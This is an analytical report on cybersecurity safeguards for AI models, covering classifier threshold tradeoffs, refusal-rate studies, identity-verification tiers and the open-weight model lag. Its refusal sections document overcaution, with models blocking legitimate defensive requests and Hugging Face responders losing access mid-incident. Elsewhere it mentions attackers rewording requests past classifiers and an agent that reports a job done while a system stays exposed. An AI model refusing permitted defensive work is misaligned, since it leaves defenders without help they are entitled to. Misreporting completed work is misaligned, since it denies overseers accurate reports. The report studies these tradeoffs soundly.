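Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the developer can set the classifier's blocking threshold at one of two levels. The results in the table are invented.

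| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, out of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Honest requests blocked, out of 9,990 | 100 | 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The stricter threshold stops two more harmful requests and blocks 400 more legitimate ones, or 200 legitimate requests for each harmful one. That is a good tradeoff if the harmful request would have produced a new attack on a power grid, but a terrible one if the attacker could get the same answer from a free model.

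An attacker can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording has a 30% chance of getting past the looser threshold and a 10% chance of getting past the stricter one, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83% with the looser threshold and 41% with the stricter one. The stricter threshold still helps, but less than the table suggests, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

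Refusals of honest requests won't be spread evenly either. If people working on security make 1,000 of the honest requests and receive 400 of the 500 blocks, 40% of their requests are blocked, compared with an average of 5% across all honest requests. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions is the same kind of average.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that is better at telling the requests apart.

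### Complaints and measurements

At the launch in June, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests. Security developers were already having trouble with the older model, Opus 4.8. In a forum thread, *Cyber blocks*, one team complained that most of its prompts to Opus 4.8 through the coding tool Cursor were blocked. Anthropic's verification form referred the team back to Cursor, which did not yet have a way to apply. If Fable 5 passed a defender's request to Opus 4.8, the request could therefore be blocked a second time.

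Katie Moussouris wrote for Luta Security in July that the new classifier had slowed defenders down, as she had predicted. She added that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid coming under export controls too. She wanted to remove only the guardrails most likely to catch defenders or to use a lot of computing. Her evidence on false alarms was mostly Anthropic's own admission, and she gave no refusal rate.

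Better figures exist for older models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weak points, and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models never refused to help with reading logs. (The team counted answers too general to act on as refusals.)

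Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the words alone predicted refusals poorly. The overall meaning of a request was a much better predictor, so the models seem to have been reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

The model refused students 21.8% of the time when they said their work was authorised, and 11.6% of the time when they did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. This result is less certain than the overall rate. Judging by the percentages, only about 6% of requests included such a claim, and students may have added it when they were asking for something sensitive. Removing the claims from refused requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%, but some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second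 try anyway.

The models in the study date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so the students had some reason to prefer Llama, the open-weight model. These figures don't cover Fable 5, which has separate classifiers in front of the model.

In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity. Fable's classifiers also check files and search results, so a log full of an attacker's commands could trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. As of September, Anthropic charged for some requests that Fable blocked before answering, but only in the areas with the lowest false-positive rates, which did not include cybersecurity.

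Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with safeguards it considers equally robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In the invented example, that would cut refusals of honest requests from 500 to roughly 200 without letting more harmful requests through, which takes a better classifier, not just a looser one. Fable 5.1 was September's model, so the figure doesn't show how the rate compares with June's.

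The biology safeguards improved sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. The model had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

Any such rate describes the safeguards on one date. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, and that a test with the classifiers off measures a model the public can't use.

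*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests by their technical content instead of their topic or stated purpose. The criteria are how much the answer contributes to an attack, the risk of that attack, the technical complexity, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. A request to repair the print server would do well, since programmers constantly ask for such repairs and a length check contributes little to an attack. A request for code that takes control of the server would do much worse.

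### The responders at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails on Hugging Face's commercial AI models blocked its responders from using them to analyse the attack. The responders used an open-weight model on their own servers instead, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026). Forensic work involves giving a model the attacker's code and commands and asking what they do, so a classifier receives much of the same text as it would during an attack.

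As the commentary observes, the guardrails constrained the defence and not the offence, but only because OpenAI had switched off the attacking models' safeguards for a test. An outsider with an ordinary account would have faced those safeguards too. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of how much safeguards hinder defenders than of how little they hinder attackers.

OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted security partners. Companies need this access before an attack, because even a quick application may take too long during one. Software agents are less able than human responders to work around a refusal. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job.

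### Access by verified identity

The developers' main response is to verify users' identities. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this to the rules that make banks identify customers before opening an account. A verified name gives the developer something to check and someone to hold responsible, though it doesn't prove good intentions.

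A researcher reported on AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their defensive work one morning and that they got approval through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program that afternoon. At the time, the programme covered only Anthropic's less capable models, while Project Glasswing gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos.

Anthropic widened that access in stages. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the US organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June operate and defend critical infrastructure. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 would run in Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans code for flaws. On 6 October, the company added Mythos to the verification programme and divided the programme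 into three tiers. It moved existing Glasswing members to the highest tier.

The table shows the terms in early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
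| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier includes Mythos, but the safeguards differ by tier. An independent researcher with Defense Access could ask Mythos to confirm the print server's flaw, but would need to belong to an approved organisation to have it write an exploit that takes control of the server. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, extortion or the mass destruction of data.

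Individuals need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A testing firm can support its application with a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. Without either, it needs at least two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old.

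Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier permits. Members normally have to let the company retain their data so that it can check for misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that an alternative entered public beta on 24 November. It checks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

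The terms of OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, let a customer's own staff use it for approved purposes, which can include malware analysis and authorised security tests. They forbid unauthorised access, credential theft and help for known malicious actors.

OpenAI applied stricter limits to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme for defenders.

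### Who is left out

Moussouris predicted in July that most organisations in need of help would never qualify for Mythos. The October tiers made this prediction much less certain, since even an individual can now apply and expect an answer within days. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the programme. Anthropic also launched free, regular scans of open-source projects by its strongest models in October (Anthropic, 2026).

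Some defenders still have no obvious way to get access. Exploit researchers who work alone and new testing firms without the required credentials can't get Red Team Access. Companies that want to sell tools in which customers prompt the model directly can't yet apply. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins, and some organisations that need help, such as small water utilities, may not have the staff to set these up.

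An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives further grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but they could exclude an honest security team because of the country it works in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that the developers now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and that this access has become a competitive advantage.

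The same October page lists secure code review and finding flaws in one's own source code among the tasks open to all users of Anthropic's generally available models. Fable 5 had refused a security review in the Amazon test. If it now does such reviews without falling back to Opus, people outside the programme have lost much less than they had in July.

### Attackers with open-weight models

Anthropic defends broad blocking as necessary for an early release. In its August post on biology, it argued that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. People in other fields would then have had to wait because of a problem unrelated to their work. The company also considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic, and in the threshold example, harm that severe justifies many false alarms.

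Security teams were no worse off than before Fable 5, when Opus 4.8 was the best model on general sale. But how well they can defend also depends on which models attackers can use. Moussouris replied that attackers have open-weight and foreign models, so restricting American ones mainly slows defenders.

In UK AISI's measurements, open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, attackers could download a comparable model between August and November 2026. The lag might be longer for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead.

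The lag means safeguards can keep the most dangerous skills from many attackers for several months, which helps a lot if defenders repair their software in that time. But defenders lose part of that head start every month that a classifier keeps them from using the best model.

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's own test, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, about 150 fewer. Some of those flaws may have been in the training data. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. A defender limited to weaker models could overlook such flaws until an attacker has a model that finds them.

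Blocking is easiest to justify for exploits and long attacks, where the best closed models have the largest lead and most defenders can do their jobs without help. It is hardest to justify for repairing ordinary code, because attackers can find flaws like those in the Amazon report with free models such as Kimi K2.7.
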